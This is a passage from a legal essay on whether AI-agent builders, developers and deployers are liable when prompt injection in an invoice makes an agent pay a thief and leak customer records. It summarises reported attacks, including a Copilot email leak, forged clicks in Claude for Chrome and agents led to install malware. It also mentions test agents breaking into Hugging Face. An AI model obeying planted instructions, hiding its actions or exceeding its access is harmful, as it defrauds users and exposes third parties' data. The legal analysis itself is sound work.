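The narrowest test requires knowledge of imminent harm. Justice Young (2001), in *MacDonald v PKT, Inc*, applied it to a Michigan concert where audience members tore up and threw turf, and Molly MacDonald broke her ankle dodging a piece. The same thing had happened at concerts in 1991 and 1994, and the organisers had planned for it. Young held that past incidents don't count. A business may assume that its customers will obey the law until a situation on the premises threatens an identifiable person, and even then it only has to make reasonable efforts to call the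 police. Marcus calls this test somewhat outdated, but the Michigan Courts (2024) were still applying it in October 2024.

Other courts look for prior similar incidents. In *Timberwalk Apartments, Partners, Inc. v. Cain*, an intruder attacked a tenant at a Houston apartment complex where the only serious crimes on record were the burglary of one car and the theft of another. The Texas Supreme Court considered how near, recent, frequent, similar and publicized any earlier crimes were, and found that the landlord could not have foreseen the attack.

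Under the most common test, courts consider all the circumstances, including earlier crimes and the nature and location of the business. A claim can succeed even if there were no similar incidents before. In *Clohesy v. Food Circus Supermarkets* (1997), a leading case, a man abducted a woman from a supermarket car park and killed her. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that the supermarket had a duty to protect its customers, although most earlier crimes there had been thefts. Critics object that this test makes businesses in any high-crime area responsible for protecting everyone.

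Marcus preferred to balance the risk of crime against the burden of preventing it, as courts in California and Tennessee already did. Under this test, a shop needs to post guards only if crime is very foreseeable, but a lower risk may require it to improve the lighting or trim the bushes. In the case before him, a robber had taken nearly $19,000 of jewellery from Shirley Posecai in a store's car park in Louisiana. There had been three crimes against people at the store in six and a half years, only one of them similar, and 83 at 13 nearby businesses. Marcus found the risk too low to require guards or the lesser measures.

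Suppose that the invoice with hidden text arrives in December 2026, that nobody has successfully attacked this distributor's agent before, and that a court is willing to apply these tests to software. They would give different answers:

| Test | Distributor | Agent builder |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent harm | No duty, unless staff had seen signs of this attack, such as failed attempts in that day's logs | No duty, unless its own monitoring had picked up the attack |
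| Prior similar incidents | Probably no duty | Depends on whether attacks on its other customers count |
| All the circumstances | Duty likely, since invoice fraud is common and the agent could pay without approval | Duty likely, since it chose to combine strangers' email with payments |
| Balancing | Duty to remove the customer records; costlier steps are doubtful | Duty likely if one redesign protects many customers |

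The second row depends on which earlier crimes count as nearby. In *Timberwalk* the court looked at a small area because crime rates vary across a city, and it remarked that several crimes at one cash machine don't make crime more likely at every machine the bank owns. But copies of an agent share the same design, so text that manipulates one copy may work on the others wherever they run. A court that followed the reason for the Texas rule would probably treat an attack on any customer using the same agent with similar permissions as nearby. The builder may know of such attacks when the distributor doesn't.

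Weighing the cost of a precaution against the expected loss can also lead to different results for the two companies. Suppose a distributor like this one has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing the full $1,040,000. Its expected loss is $1,040 a year, of which $1,000 comes from the customer records. Removing the records is clearly worthwhile, but hiring another employee to check payments is not. If the builder serves 500 such distributors, however, their combined expected loss is $520,000 a year, which would justify a substantial redesign.

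### The record of attacks by December 2026

Whether a company should have foreseen an attack depends on what it knew or could have learned beforehand. By the end of 2026, a company could have learned a good deal about attacks of this kind, though the evidence of attempts is much stronger than the evidence of losses.

Researchers had repeatedly manipulated products that customers were using. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customer had been harmed. The bunq test followed in April 2026, and several more followed in July. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described four pieces of research published in about ten days. In one, Manifold Security found that any browser extension could take over Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and have it read the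 user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The product waited for a click before running one of nine built-in tasks but never checked that the click was real, so six lines of code could forge it. If the user had switched on a mode that lets Claude act without asking, Claude read the data silently.

Later that month, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, reported a warning that attackers could use a single phishing link to start creating malicious agents with OpenAI's tool for building workplace agents. In August, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, researchers found files on 120 web domains that were meant to guide AI systems and contained unclaimed references, which criminals could exploit to get agents to install malware. The article's title refers to suspicious code already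 inside corporate networks, which goes beyond a laboratory result but does not establish that anyone lost money.

The evidence that criminals use the technique dates mostly from the second half of 2026. In July, Zscaler discovered websites that target agents, as Mascellino reported. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way. The October invoice campaign, which Sublime Security reported, is the closest match to the invented case.

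The companies that sell the models had also warned of the risk. After OpenAI's admission in 2025 and Anthropic's published test results, neither company could easily argue that it did not know.

Neither the bunq test nor the October campaign is known to have cost anyone money through a manipulated agent. There seems to be no reliable public total of such losses, and the documented losses are small compared with the number of warnings. A defendant could argue that the risk was remote because so few losses have been proven despite so much publicity. The customers could reply that victims have little reason to publicise a loss and may never learn its cause, since planted text can include instructions for the agent to hide what it did.

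This gap matters more in some states than in others. Texas courts would give little weight to a researcher's demonstration, except as publicity, because it is not a crime. The October campaign was a crime whether or not it succeeded. Under tests that consider all the circumstances or balance risk against burden, a court could also use the demonstrations, because they show how the attack works and what might stop it.

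### Whether a general warning is enough

If a warning that agents are vulnerable made every attack foreseeable, anyone who used an agent would have a duty to guard against every crime committed through it. Judges raised the same objection long before AI. In *Kline*, Wilkey quotes a New Jersey Supreme Court decision which observed that "everyone can foresee the commission of crime virtually anywhere". Young went further in *MacDonald* and argued that foreseeability is therefore the wrong basis for a duty.

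Wilkey answered that the New Jersey court had treated "foreseeable" as if it meant "possible". A landlord has no duty to guard against an attack that is merely possible, but must guard against one that is probable and predictable, as it was in a building where robberies were increasing.

*Posecai* offers a closer parallel to an industry-wide warning. In a separate opinion, Justice Lemmon noted that the retailer's 1994 survey of crime at its stores had found that most offences against customers and employees happened in car parks. Despite this national pattern, Lemmon agreed that the retailer had not acted unreasonably by leaving out expensive guards and cameras at the store in question, at least in daylight, because that store's car park had been almost free of crime.

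On that reasoning, the British warning about prompt injection proves little by itself about a purchasing agent in one warehouse. The October campaign is more specific evidence, since the attackers emailed invoices aimed at agents, although they did not ask the agents to pay. A company that sold invoice-paying agents in December 2026 would struggle to argue that a similar attack was merely possible. It would have had a much better case in early 2025, because courts judge foreseeability without hindsight.

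The objection also has less force against software companies than against shops. Young's concern was turning merchants into a private police force with no real control over sudden violence. A software company decides in advance which tools an invoice can cause its agent to use, and the police can't change that design for it. The most defensible position is probably that a company must take easy precautions, such as removing unneeded access, once there is a general warning, but must take burdensome ones only when there is evidence of attacks on similar agents.

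### The kind of harm and the way it happens

A company can be liable for failing to guard against an attack even if it couldn't have predicted exactly how the attack would unfold. The classic authority is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case decided by the House of Lords. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, a lamp fell into the hole, and an explosion badly burned one of them. He recovered damages because burns from the lamps were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. The Texas court applied the same idea to crime in *Timberwalk*, requiring only that the general danger be foreseeable.

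The builder therefore gains little by showing that nobody had seen this particular hidden text before. It had to foresee that an outsider might use material the agent reads to make the agent misdirect money or disclose data, but not the details of how, such as the wording, the file type or the invented supplier.

It is hard to decide how broadly to describe the harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked an asbestos cement cover into a vat of very hot liquid. A splash was foreseeable, but the cover instead reacted in the heat and caused an eruption. The English Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different danger and denied liability. A builder that had prepared only for planted text could similarly argue that the forged click in Claude for Chrome was a new kind of harm. It seems more natural to describe the click as another way for an outsider to take over the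 agent, because the user's private email leaks either way. But a judge who describes the risk narrowly could reach the opposite result.

The two parts of the invented loss might also differ in how foreseeable they were. Someone who gives an agent a payment limit of $50,000 has obviously considered that it might pay the wrong person. Fraud against 2,000 customers happens only if criminals go on to use the stolen records. That step is unsurprising, since fraud is a common reason for stealing such records, but a company that never realised the agent could open them will say it foresaw only the payment loss.

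### What each company knew

Knowledge was unevenly spread along the chain:

- The model developer knew that planted text sometimes works and roughly how often its tests had failed. It did not know that this distributor allowed payments of $50,000 without approval.
- The distributor knew its payment limit, its suppliers and the value of its customer records. It also knew about ordinary invoice fraud, but may never have heard of text that targets an AI agent.
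- The builder knew that one model would read strangers' email and control payments, and as a specialist it should have followed the published attacks.
- The employee probably knew only that the agent processed invoices, and the customers may not have known that it existed.

The argument from foreseeability is therefore strongest against the builder, which has no relationship with the customers. The distributor has that relationship but can more plausibly say it did not know of the technique. If the builder had warned the distributor in writing to keep personal data away from the agent, the distributor could no longer say it had no reason to foresee the leak. The warning would also be some evidence that the builder took care, although it is a weak substitute for a safe default setting.

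### The narrower English approach

English courts give foreseeability less weight. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), another Scottish appeal, a company left a disused cinema empty and vandals started a fire that damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords found the company not liable. In an influential speech, Lord Goff said that defendants are generally not responsible for other people's deliberate wrongdoing, even if it is foreseeable. He made exceptions for defendants who had taken on responsibility for the victim, controlled the wrongdoer, or created or knowingly tolerated a source of danger that others might set off.

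The UK Supreme Court has since distinguished making matters worse from failing to make them better. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), police officers were liable to a passer-by who was knocked over when they tried to arrest a suspect on a busy street, because the attempt had put her in danger. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley* (2024), officers who removed a warning sign from an icy road and left were not liable for a later fatal crash, because the road was no more dangerous than if they had never come.

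The customers would therefore have to argue that connecting strangers' email to payments and personal records created a new source of danger. That is a reasonable argument against the builder and the distributor, but even a long list of published attacks would not be enough without it.

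## When the attacker's crime ends the company's liability

A company that owed the customers a duty and took too little care can still escape liability if the attacker's crime was a superseding cause, a later act that the law treats as replacing the company's carelessness as the legal cause of the harm. If the attacker's hidden text counts as one, the builder and the distributor owe the customers nothing, however careless they were. Otherwise they remain liable, and the attacker's guilt affects only how a court divides the damages.

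The claimant must first prove factual cause, meaning that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. The court then considers whether a later event should relieve the defendant of liability.

### Whether better care would have prevented the loss

Factual cause is easy to prove when the missing precaution was an architectural safeguard, such as denying the agent access to the customer records or checking every account against a supplier register. Each would have prevented its part of the loss, whatever instructions the hidden text contained.

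Causation is harder to prove against a model developer accused of poor training, because better training only lowers the odds that an attack succeeds. Suppose the developer's model obeyed text of this kind 1 percent of the time, and a carefully trained model would have obeyed it 0.6 percent of the time. In toxic chemical cases, which raise the same difficulty, some courts ask whether the defendant more than doubled the risk, since only then is it more likely than not that the defendant caused this particular loss. This developer did not double the risk, so the claim would fail at the first step. The filter in the earlier example would have cut the rate from 1 percent to 0.25 percent, so a builder that left it out made the risk four times as high, and a claim against that builder would pass the test.

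A claimant with good logs does not have to rely on averages. An expert could run the same invoice through the same agent thousands of times, with and without the missing safeguard, and count how often the agent sends the money. In a lawsuit over a mugging in an unlit parking lot, no one can rerun the crime with the lights on to make the same comparison. But the experiment with the agent is possible only if someone kept the invoice and the developer still has the old model.

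Even a proven factual cause may be too remote for liability, and courts have traditionally drawn the line at a deliberate crime. In *Port Auths. of NY & NJ v. Arcadian Corp* (1999), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted New York's highest court, which explained that the law stops tracing consequences at some point for reasons of convenience, policy and "a rough sense of justice".

### From the malicious match to the modern rule

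One evening in June 1907, a railroad tank car derailed in Louisville and leaked gasoline into the street for hours. Charles Duerr struck a match a block away, and the explosion threw John Watson out of bed and fractured his jaw. Duerr said he had been lighting a cigar, but the railroad had dismissed him that morning, and two witnesses had heard him suggest setting the gasoline on fire.

In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & R.R. Co* (1910), the Court of Appeals of Kentucky, then the state's highest court, held that the railroad's liability depended on why Duerr struck the match. A negligent railroad was liable if he was merely careless, because somebody was likely to strike a match in a street full of gas, but not if he meant to cause the explosion, because it did not have to anticipate a crime. The trial judge had decided Duerr's motive himself, so the Court of Appeals sent the case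 back for a jury to decide it.

Either way, the railroad's conduct and Watson's injuries were the same, and the obvious precaution was to maintain the track. Applied to AI agents, the rule would produce odd results. A builder could be liable if its agent mistook a stray line in a genuine supplier's invoice for an order, but not if a thief had written the same line on purpose. Companies would win nearly every prompt injection case, because the instructions are almost always planted deliberately.

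Modern courts can still treat a crime as a superseding cause, but they no longer do so automatically. In New York, a deliberate crime generally ends the careless party's liability unless the crime was reasonably foreseeable. Judge Hellerstein of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York gives an example in *In Re September 11 Litigation* (2003). A police officer shot his wife, and she sued the city for failing to identify officers who were unfit to carry guns. The city blamed the officer's crime but lost, because it should have foreseen a shooting by an unfit officer.

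In Oklahoma, a later event is a superseding cause if it was unforeseeable, directly caused the injury and was completely independent of the original carelessness, according to the Tenth Circuit (2000), the federal appeals court that covers the state.

A change in the rules on damages helps explain this one. In 1910 courts generally could not divide damages according to fault, so a slightly careless company might have to pay for all the harm caused by someone else's crime. A court that can assign each party a share has less reason to free the company from liability entirely.

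### The Restatement rules

Section 442 of the Second Restatement lists six considerations for deciding whether a later act is a superseding cause. The table shows how they apply to the builder in the invented case.

| Consideration | The $40,000 invoice |
|---|---|
| Does the harm differ in kind from what the carelessness would otherwise have caused? | No, since a wrong payment and a data leak are what loose permissions threaten |
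| Does the later act seem extraordinary in hindsight? | Hardly, after the October 2026 invoice campaign |
| Did it operate independently of the situation the defendant created? | Partly: the attacker chose to steal, but needed an agent that could pay |
| Was it the act of a third person? | Yes |
| Did that person wrong the victim and become liable? | Yes |
| How blameworthy is that person? | Very |

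The last three answers favour the defendant in almost any case about a crime, so the list rarely settles such a case. The next sections are more specific. Sections 443 to 446 deal mostly with normal reactions to the defendant's carelessness, such as running from danger, which do not relieve the defendant of liability. Under section 447, another person's carelessness also does not relieve the defendant if it was foreseeable, or if a reasonable person who knew the situation would not find it highly extraordinary.

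Under Section 448, which covers deliberate wrongdoing, a third party's crime is a superseding cause that ends the defendant's liability, even if the defendant's carelessness gave the criminal the opportunity. The defendant can still be liable if they should have realised, when they were careless, that such an opportunity might arise and that someone might take it.

Under Section 449, which covers the claimant's best case, a crime does not relieve the defendant of liability if the likelihood of that crime is one of the hazards that made the conduct careless. FindLaw's *Judge Hellerstein's Ruling on the September 11 Suits* gives the example of a building owner, whose duty to fit secure locks on the front door is no weaker just because the locks are there to keep out criminals.

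In *Johnston v. Harris* (1972), the Michigan Supreme Court applied both sections to a similar building. An elderly tenant in Detroit was reaching for his front door when a young man waiting in the dim, unlocked vestibule hit and robbed him. The lower courts had found no adequate proof that the landlord's carelessness was the legal cause. Chief Justice Kavanagh disagreed with their approach because the tenant claimed that poor lighting and an unlocked door in a high-crime area attracted robbers.

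Kavanagh also cited an Alabama case involving something closer to a commercial product. An insurer sold a policy on a child's life to the child's aunt, who had no insurable interest in it, and the aunt murdered the child. The court left the jury to decide whether the murder was a foreseeable result of issuing the policy.

The order of the questions also matters in Michigan, because a claimant might fail on duty before reaching section 449. Justice Young applied a narrow duty rule to merchants there in 2001.

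Under section 29 of the Third Restatement, a defendant is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made its conduct careless. Section 34 applies the same limit when an independent act, including a crime, also caused the harm. Hellerstein illustrates the limit with a New York case, *Di Ponzio v. Riordan* (1997), in which filling station attendants let a customer leave his engine running and the car rolled back into another person. The station was not liable, because drivers turn off their engines at the pump to prevent fires, and a rolling car was a different danger.

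A builder who lets an agent pay whoever an invoice names is careless mainly because a thief might write the invoice. If a thief does, the loss comes from the same risk that made the builder careless, so the crime is not a superseding cause under sections 29 and 34. The same reasoning would satisfy section 449.

### Bombs made from fertiliser

Courts have nevertheless blamed the criminal alone in cases where the danger was well known. In 1993 terrorists exploded a bomb under the World Trade Center, killing six people. The Port Authority, which owned the center, sued companies that had allegedly made the ammonium nitrate and urea in the bomb.

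The court had to assume the Port Authority's allegations were true, and they were strong. Protesters had bombed a University of Wisconsin building with ammonium nitrate more than 20 years earlier. A process patented in 1968 stopped the fertiliser from detonating and added little to its cost, and after 1985 any manufacturer could use the process free of charge. Britain and Ireland had regulated the explosive kind, and Peru had banned sales of both fertilisers in 1992.

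The Third Circuit still refused to let the case go to a jury. Judge Roth reasoned that the products were harmless until the terrorists mixed them with other chemicals, and that the makers had no control over the products after selling them. Because earlier incidents were scattered over several decades, she considered another such bombing only a remote possibility. The terrorists' acts therefore superseded any defect in the fertiliser.

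Roth added that foreseeability might not have helped the Port Authority under New York law. She relied on a case in which someone had put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol and returned them to a shop, and a customer died. The same kind of tampering had happened four years earlier, and the claimant argued that solid tablets would have been harder to poison. The court held that the manufacturer had no duty to design its product to frustrate criminals.

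The second case, *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives*, arose from the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. The bombing killed 168 people, according to LexPlug's *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives, USA, Inc*. The claimants alleged that ICI's ammonium nitrate was explosive grade. The trial court, in *Gaines-Tabb v. Ici Explosives USA, Inc* (1996), found that the company owed them no duty. The appeals court upheld the result in 1998 on a different ground, superseding cause. It held that the bombing was unforeseeable, independent of the company's acts and sufficient by itself to cause the injuries.

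That last finding is hard to accept literally, since the bombers could not have built that bomb without ammonium nitrate. The Kentucky court had reasoned more carefully about the match, which could not have caused the explosion without the gas. Like the match, hidden text in an inbox is harmless until an agent with power over money or data reads it.

### Hijacked aircraft

In September 2001 terrorists hijacked four airliners and flew three of them into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. Victims and property owners sued the airlines, their security contractors and the owners of the towers. Claimants from the Pentagon crash and from the fourth plane, which crashed in Pennsylvania, also sued Boeing, which had made both planes. These defendants asked Judge Hellerstein to dismiss the claims, and with minor exceptions he refused.

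The airlines argued that nobody had used a hijacked airliner to destroy a building before. Hellerstein answered that a hijacked plane might well crash and kill people on the ground, whatever the hijackers intended. The owners of the towers argued that the attack was too extraordinary for them to be liable for fireproofing and escape routes. He replied that such precautions were meant for large fires, and that the claimants alleged better ones would have let many more people escape.

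Boeing's argument is the most useful for software companies. The claimants said that its cockpit doors were too easy to force. Besides the two fertiliser cases, Boeing relied on two others in which a third party's act had relieved the defendant:

- In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Patterson* (1963), a six-year-old boy threw a railway switch and derailed a train. The railroad had used that type of switch for over 40 years, nobody had tampered with this one before, and preventing it would have meant posting staff at every switch.
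- In a 1985 case about Korean Air Lines flight 007, Soviet fighters had shot down an airliner that strayed off course, allegedly because of a fault in its navigation system. Boeing could not have foreseen that a state would break international conventions in this way, and had no means of preventing it.

Hellerstein distinguished both cases because an intruder taking over the cockpit was "the very risk" that Boeing should have foreseen. Boeing also argued that the hijackers were not the intended users of its doors. Hellerstein pointed out that this argument would prevent any maker of doors and locks from ever being liable to the people behind them.

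He distinguished the fertiliser cases mainly by control and purpose. The manufacturers could not control who bought and altered their product, while the airlines controlled who and what came aboard. The airlines also screened passengers because of hijackers. His appeal to foreseeability is less convincing, because criminals had made bombs from fertiliser before 1993, but nobody had flown a hijacked airliner into a skyscraper before 2001.

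Control does not fully explain the results either, because Boeing had no more control over its aircraft after selling them than the fertiliser makers had over their fertiliser. The purpose of the precaution explains more. A cockpit door's main job is to keep people out, and a door that anyone can force does that badly, but fertiliser still feeds crops even if someone can make a bomb from it.

On that view, the builder resembles Boeing and, in some respects, the airlines. Limits on what an agent may pay exist partly to stop thieves. The attacker uses the inbox the agent was built to read and doesn't alter the agent itself, whereas the bombers altered the fertiliser. A builder that runs the agent as an online service also keeps control of it after the sale and can change its design within a day.

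The model developer falls between the two. Its model resembles a raw material because it has many uses and can't move money until someone adds tools. But the model already tends to obey planted text when it leaves the developer, so the attacker doesn't create that tendency.

The September 11 ruling has limits as a precedent for software. Before any evidence was presented, Hellerstein decided only that the claims could proceed, and he expressly made no finding that the airlines were careless. A federal statute had capped the defendants' liability at their insurance cover, which made it easier for him to dismiss fears of unlimited liability. He also relied on a New York decision that protects people with physical injuries or property damage and excludes those who lost only money, as the distributor's customers did.

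Hellerstein later dismissed some of the property claims, a decision Sebok (2009) approved of in *The District Court Decision in the Remaining 9/11 Litigation*. The towers' owner had argued that American Airlines could have prevented the strike on the second tower, which a United Airlines plane had hit. In 2012, however, Hellerstein ruled that both airlines had to stand trial on a negligence claim by World Trade Center Properties (JURIST, *Federal judge rules airlines must stand trial for 9/11 negligence claim*, 2012).

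### Whether the rule only repeats the question of carelessness

Sections 448 and 449 can be criticized as redundant. A jury that finds the builder careless for letting strangers' text direct payments has already decided that theft was likely enough to guard against, so it doesn't need to decide separately whether the theft was foreseeable.

The fertiliser cases support this criticism. In *Gaines-Tabb*, the trial court found no duty and the appeals court found a superseding cause, on the same allegations and with the same result. In *Arcadian*, Roth relied on both grounds and gave similar reasons for each.

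However, when the defendant was careless about some other danger, whether the crime ends its liability is a separate question. In *Watson*, the railroad may have neglected its track, and the obvious danger was an accidental fire. The court still had to decide whether arson was also among the dangers, even if its answer was too generous to the railroad. Suppose the distributor's only fault was letting the agent pay large invoices without a check on the amounts, which models sometimes misread. If a thief then diverts a payment for the correct amount, the distributor's failure to check amounts would not settle whether it is liable for the theft.

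The doctrine also affects whether a judge or a jury decides the case. Judges decide whether a duty exists, while juries usually decide breach and legal cause unless no reasonable jury could disagree. At a hearing in *Arcadian*, the trial judge said that a jury would probably find for the Port Authority. He dismissed the case anyway, and the Third Circuit agreed that a jury had nothing to consider. A software company therefore has good reason to plead superseding cause, even when the defence duplicates the question of breach, because it might end the case before the claimants see any internal documents.

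The criticism seems right when a builder's only alleged fault is that it ignored prompt injection. The defence may matter more for the distributor, because the distributor could have been careless for several reasons.

### Three versions of the invoice

In the basic version, the attacker sends an invoice containing ordinary hidden text in December 2026. The attacker's crime probably doesn't supersede the builder's carelessness, because the risk of manipulation by a stranger is what made the design careless. The same is true of the distributor if it should have known that a thief could reach its records through the agent. The model developer has a better chance of escaping liability, because the claimants may be unable to prove that a more carefully developed model would have resisted this text.

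The customers' claim is weakest on what happened after the leak. The first crime took their records, but they lost $1,000,000 only when fraudsters used those records against them. That second crime is foreseeable, but every defendant can still blame it for the loss. The customers must also prove that the fraudsters used these records and not copies from another breach. The distributor faces neither problem in claiming its own $40,000.

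Suppose instead that the invoice contains no hidden words, but unusual spacing in its figures causes the model to pay a different account, a trick nobody has described before. The builder would probably still be liable. The hazard is the same as before, since a stranger's document redirected a payment, and looking up the account in a supplier register would also have prevented it. Hellerstein's treatment of Boeing helps the claimants, because Virginia law required Boeing to foresee only that some injury might result, not how.

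As with the forged click in Claude for Chrome, a judge who defines the danger narrowly, as "instructions hidden in text", could find that the new trick falls outside it and that the crime is a superseding cause. A claim against the model developer would probably fail earlier, on factual cause, if training on every known attack would not have made the model resist this one. The builder would also have a strong defence if the attacker had broken into the payment software and rewritten the register itself, because no reasonable limit on the agent would have helped.

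In the last version, the payment software stops the $40,000 payment and warns the distributor's employee that the account is new, does not match the supplier's usual one and may be fraudulent. The employee approves the payment anyway. This approval is also a careless act that comes between the builder's design and the loss, so section 447 applies to it. Employees often click through warnings, and a builder should expect that. But few would knowingly ignore a warning this specific, and a court might well find the approval extraordinary enough to be a superseding cause. It might also find that a builder who gave such a warning was not careless about the payment.

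The distributor would therefore recover little or none of its $40,000 from the builder, since the law generally treats an employee's carelessness at work as the employer's own. But approving the payment did not cause the agent to email the customers' records, so the employee's mistake is not a defense to the customers' claim unless the same warning covered the email.

The builder's defence depends on its evidence about the warning. The builder would need a log showing what the employee saw, and preferably proof that the warning's text came from the payment software and not from the manipulated model.

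### The agent's own decision

A company might instead argue that the agent was the superseding cause, because the attacker only wrote some text and a model whose output nobody can fully predict then followed the instructions in it. This argument would at least be familiar if the agent were a person, such as a purchasing clerk who took a bribe.

The doctrine of superseding cause fits an AI agent poorly. An agent is not a third person and cannot pay a share of the damages. The builder's design was careless because it let the agent follow planted text, so treating that failure as a new cause would excuse the builder because its product had failed. Boeing's argument about the intended users of its cockpit doors had the same flaw. The agent's unpredictability does not help the company much either, because a company that knows it cannot predict the agent has more reason to limit what the agent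 can do.

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), usually called AB 316, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor approved it in October 2025, and according to the law firm Baker Botts it took effect on January 1, 2026. In the invented case, it covers the model developer, the builder and the distributor.

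Legislators acted against the defence before it had caused much trouble. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no defendant who had used it successfully. Its one example was a case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly promised a passenger a discount. The airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay the passenger.

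The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) uses a hypothetical navigation company to explain how AB 316 relates to superseding cause. The company skips recommended tests, and its software accelerates a self-driving car at a road closure, injuring a pedestrian. Under AB 316, the company cannot argue that the software's "decision" was an independent cause, but the pedestrian must still show that the design or testing was careless.

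Much remains open to defendants. AB 316 expressly preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that another person or company was at fault. In a California court:

- The builder could still argue that the attacker's crime was unforeseeable and superseded its own carelessness.
- The distributor could still blame the builder's design, and the builder could blame the distributor's permissions.
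- The model developer could still argue that better training would not have stopped this text.
- None of them could argue that the agent simply decided to pay.

TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the law would create strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) and would remove arguments about foreseeability and user error. The enacted text does not support that reading. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had earlier made a stronger objection, that courts might read the original bill as excluding any evidence about how the AI behaved. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records an amendment of September 2, 2025 that clarified which defences and evidence remain available.

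In the version with the strangely spaced figures, it could still be difficult to separate the forbidden defence from a permitted one. A company can't argue that "the agent acted on its own", but it can argue that "nobody could have foreseen that the agent would read spacing as an order", and a lawyer can easily turn the first argument into the second. AB 316 matters more for an agent like Alice's, which hacked a server although no outsider had manipulated it, because when there is an attacker, the statute lets the companies blame the attacker.

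## How courts have ruled when hackers caused the loss

As of December 2026, no American court appears to have decided who pays when an outsider manipulates a company's AI agent. The closest rulings come from private lawsuits over data breaches, in which customers, banks or investors sue the company that was hacked. The hackers are usually as hard to reach as the sender of the $40,000 invoice. The companies argue, as the builder and the distributor would, that they owed the plaintiffs no duty and that the crime was a superseding cause.

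The 2026 lawsuits over an attack by OpenAI's agents differ because no outsider had manipulated the agents, so OpenAI has no criminal to blame. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The suit is pending, and it resembles the case of Alice's agent more than that of the invoice.

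Most of the data-breach rulings decide only whether a claim can continue. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether they would add up to a valid claim. On a motion for summary judgment, which usually comes after the parties have exchanged evidence, the judge asks whether a reasonable jury could find for the claimant. If the claim survives either motion, the case continues without any finding yet that the company is liable.

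### Sonic and the password that always worked

Between April and October 2017, hackers stole payment card data from 762 Sonic drive-in restaurants. Franchisees owned the restaurants, but Sonic designed the general set-up of the payment system. It also ran a private network through which Infor, a vendor, could service the restaurants' tills remotely. The hackers got in with a username and password that Sonic had created for Infor.

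Sonic had left this connection permanently open, and it accepted logins from abroad. Logging in took only a weak password, without multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone). Sonic had no central log that would alert anyone to suspicious activity, so the hackers kept collecting card data for more than six months. Banks that had to reissue cards and refund fraudulent charges sued Sonic for negligence.

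Sonic blamed Infor and denied having any duty to protect the banks from criminals. Judge Gwin disagreed in *In re Sonic Corp. Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2021). Oklahoma recognises a duty when a company's own affirmative act exposes someone to a high risk of crime, as Washington did in the cases about the bus and the shotgun shells. Gwin found that Sonic had acted when it opened the connection and issued the password. Sonic also knew the danger, because other retailers had suffered similar breaches.

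Sonic had to meet the Oklahoma test for superseding cause that had protected the fertiliser company in *Gaines-Tabb*. It had to show that the theft was independent of Sonic's own carelessness, enough by itself to cause the harm, and not reasonably foreseeable. Gwin found that a jury could reject all three arguments. The theft was hardly enough by itself, because the hackers could not have reached the restaurants without the access point Sonic had built. He therefore denied summary judgment and left causation to a jury.

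He also had unusually good evidence that better care would have stopped the hackers. Sonic's other remote logins already used multi-factor authentication, and when Sonic switched it on for Infor's login, the hackers lost access. This is close to the experiment in which an expert reruns the malicious invoice with the missing safeguard in place. But a jury might never hear about the repair, because federal rules generally bar using later repairs to prove negligence.

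*Sonic* is the most useful of these rulings for the distributor's customers because the banks had also lost only money, and because it is the only ruling for claimants discussed here in which the judge looked at evidence and not just allegations. Sonic's position resembles the builder's, since it designed a system that other businesses used and left a powerful connection open to anyone with the right password. The builder's agent is in one way easier to exploit, because the attacker needs only an email address. But Judge Gwin was a federal trial judge applying one state's law, so other courts don't have to follow his ruling.

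### Mint Mobile and the second crime

The customers lost their $1,000,000 after the attacker took their records and fraudsters then used them. A suit against Mint Mobile, a phone company, involved a similar gap between breach and loss.

Hackers took customer data from the phone carrier Mint between June 8 and June 10, 2021. At 8:08 a.m. on June 11, a thief used the data to move Daniel Fraser's phone number to another carrier. Many online accounts let users who forget their password regain access with a code sent to their phone, so whoever controls the number can often get in. At 9:19 the thief began emptying Fraser's account at a separate cryptocurrency company, and eventually took cryptocurrency worth $466,000. Fraser alleged that he had added a PIN to his Mint account three days before the transfer and that Mint had bypassed it.

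Mint asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its breach was too remote from the theft and that several independent crimes came in between. In *Fraser v. Mint Mobile, LLC* (April 2022), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the alleged chain of events direct enough. In extracts published by the law firm Severson & Werson, Judge Alsup addressed superseding cause by noting that number hijacking was a known national problem and that Mint had allegedly given the criminals everything they needed. He contrasted this with a case in which someone attacked by robbers near a public telephone booth sued the phone company, claiming that the booth attracted criminals to the area.

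Alsup's reasoning helps the customers with their second step, since selling or exploiting stolen records is at least as well known as number hijacking. Their facts are weaker on timing. Fraser lost his money 71 minutes after the hijacking and within days of the breach, which suggested a connection. Fraudsters may wait months before they use customer records, and by then the same details may have leaked from somewhere else.

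### Cloudflare and a victim it had never dealt with

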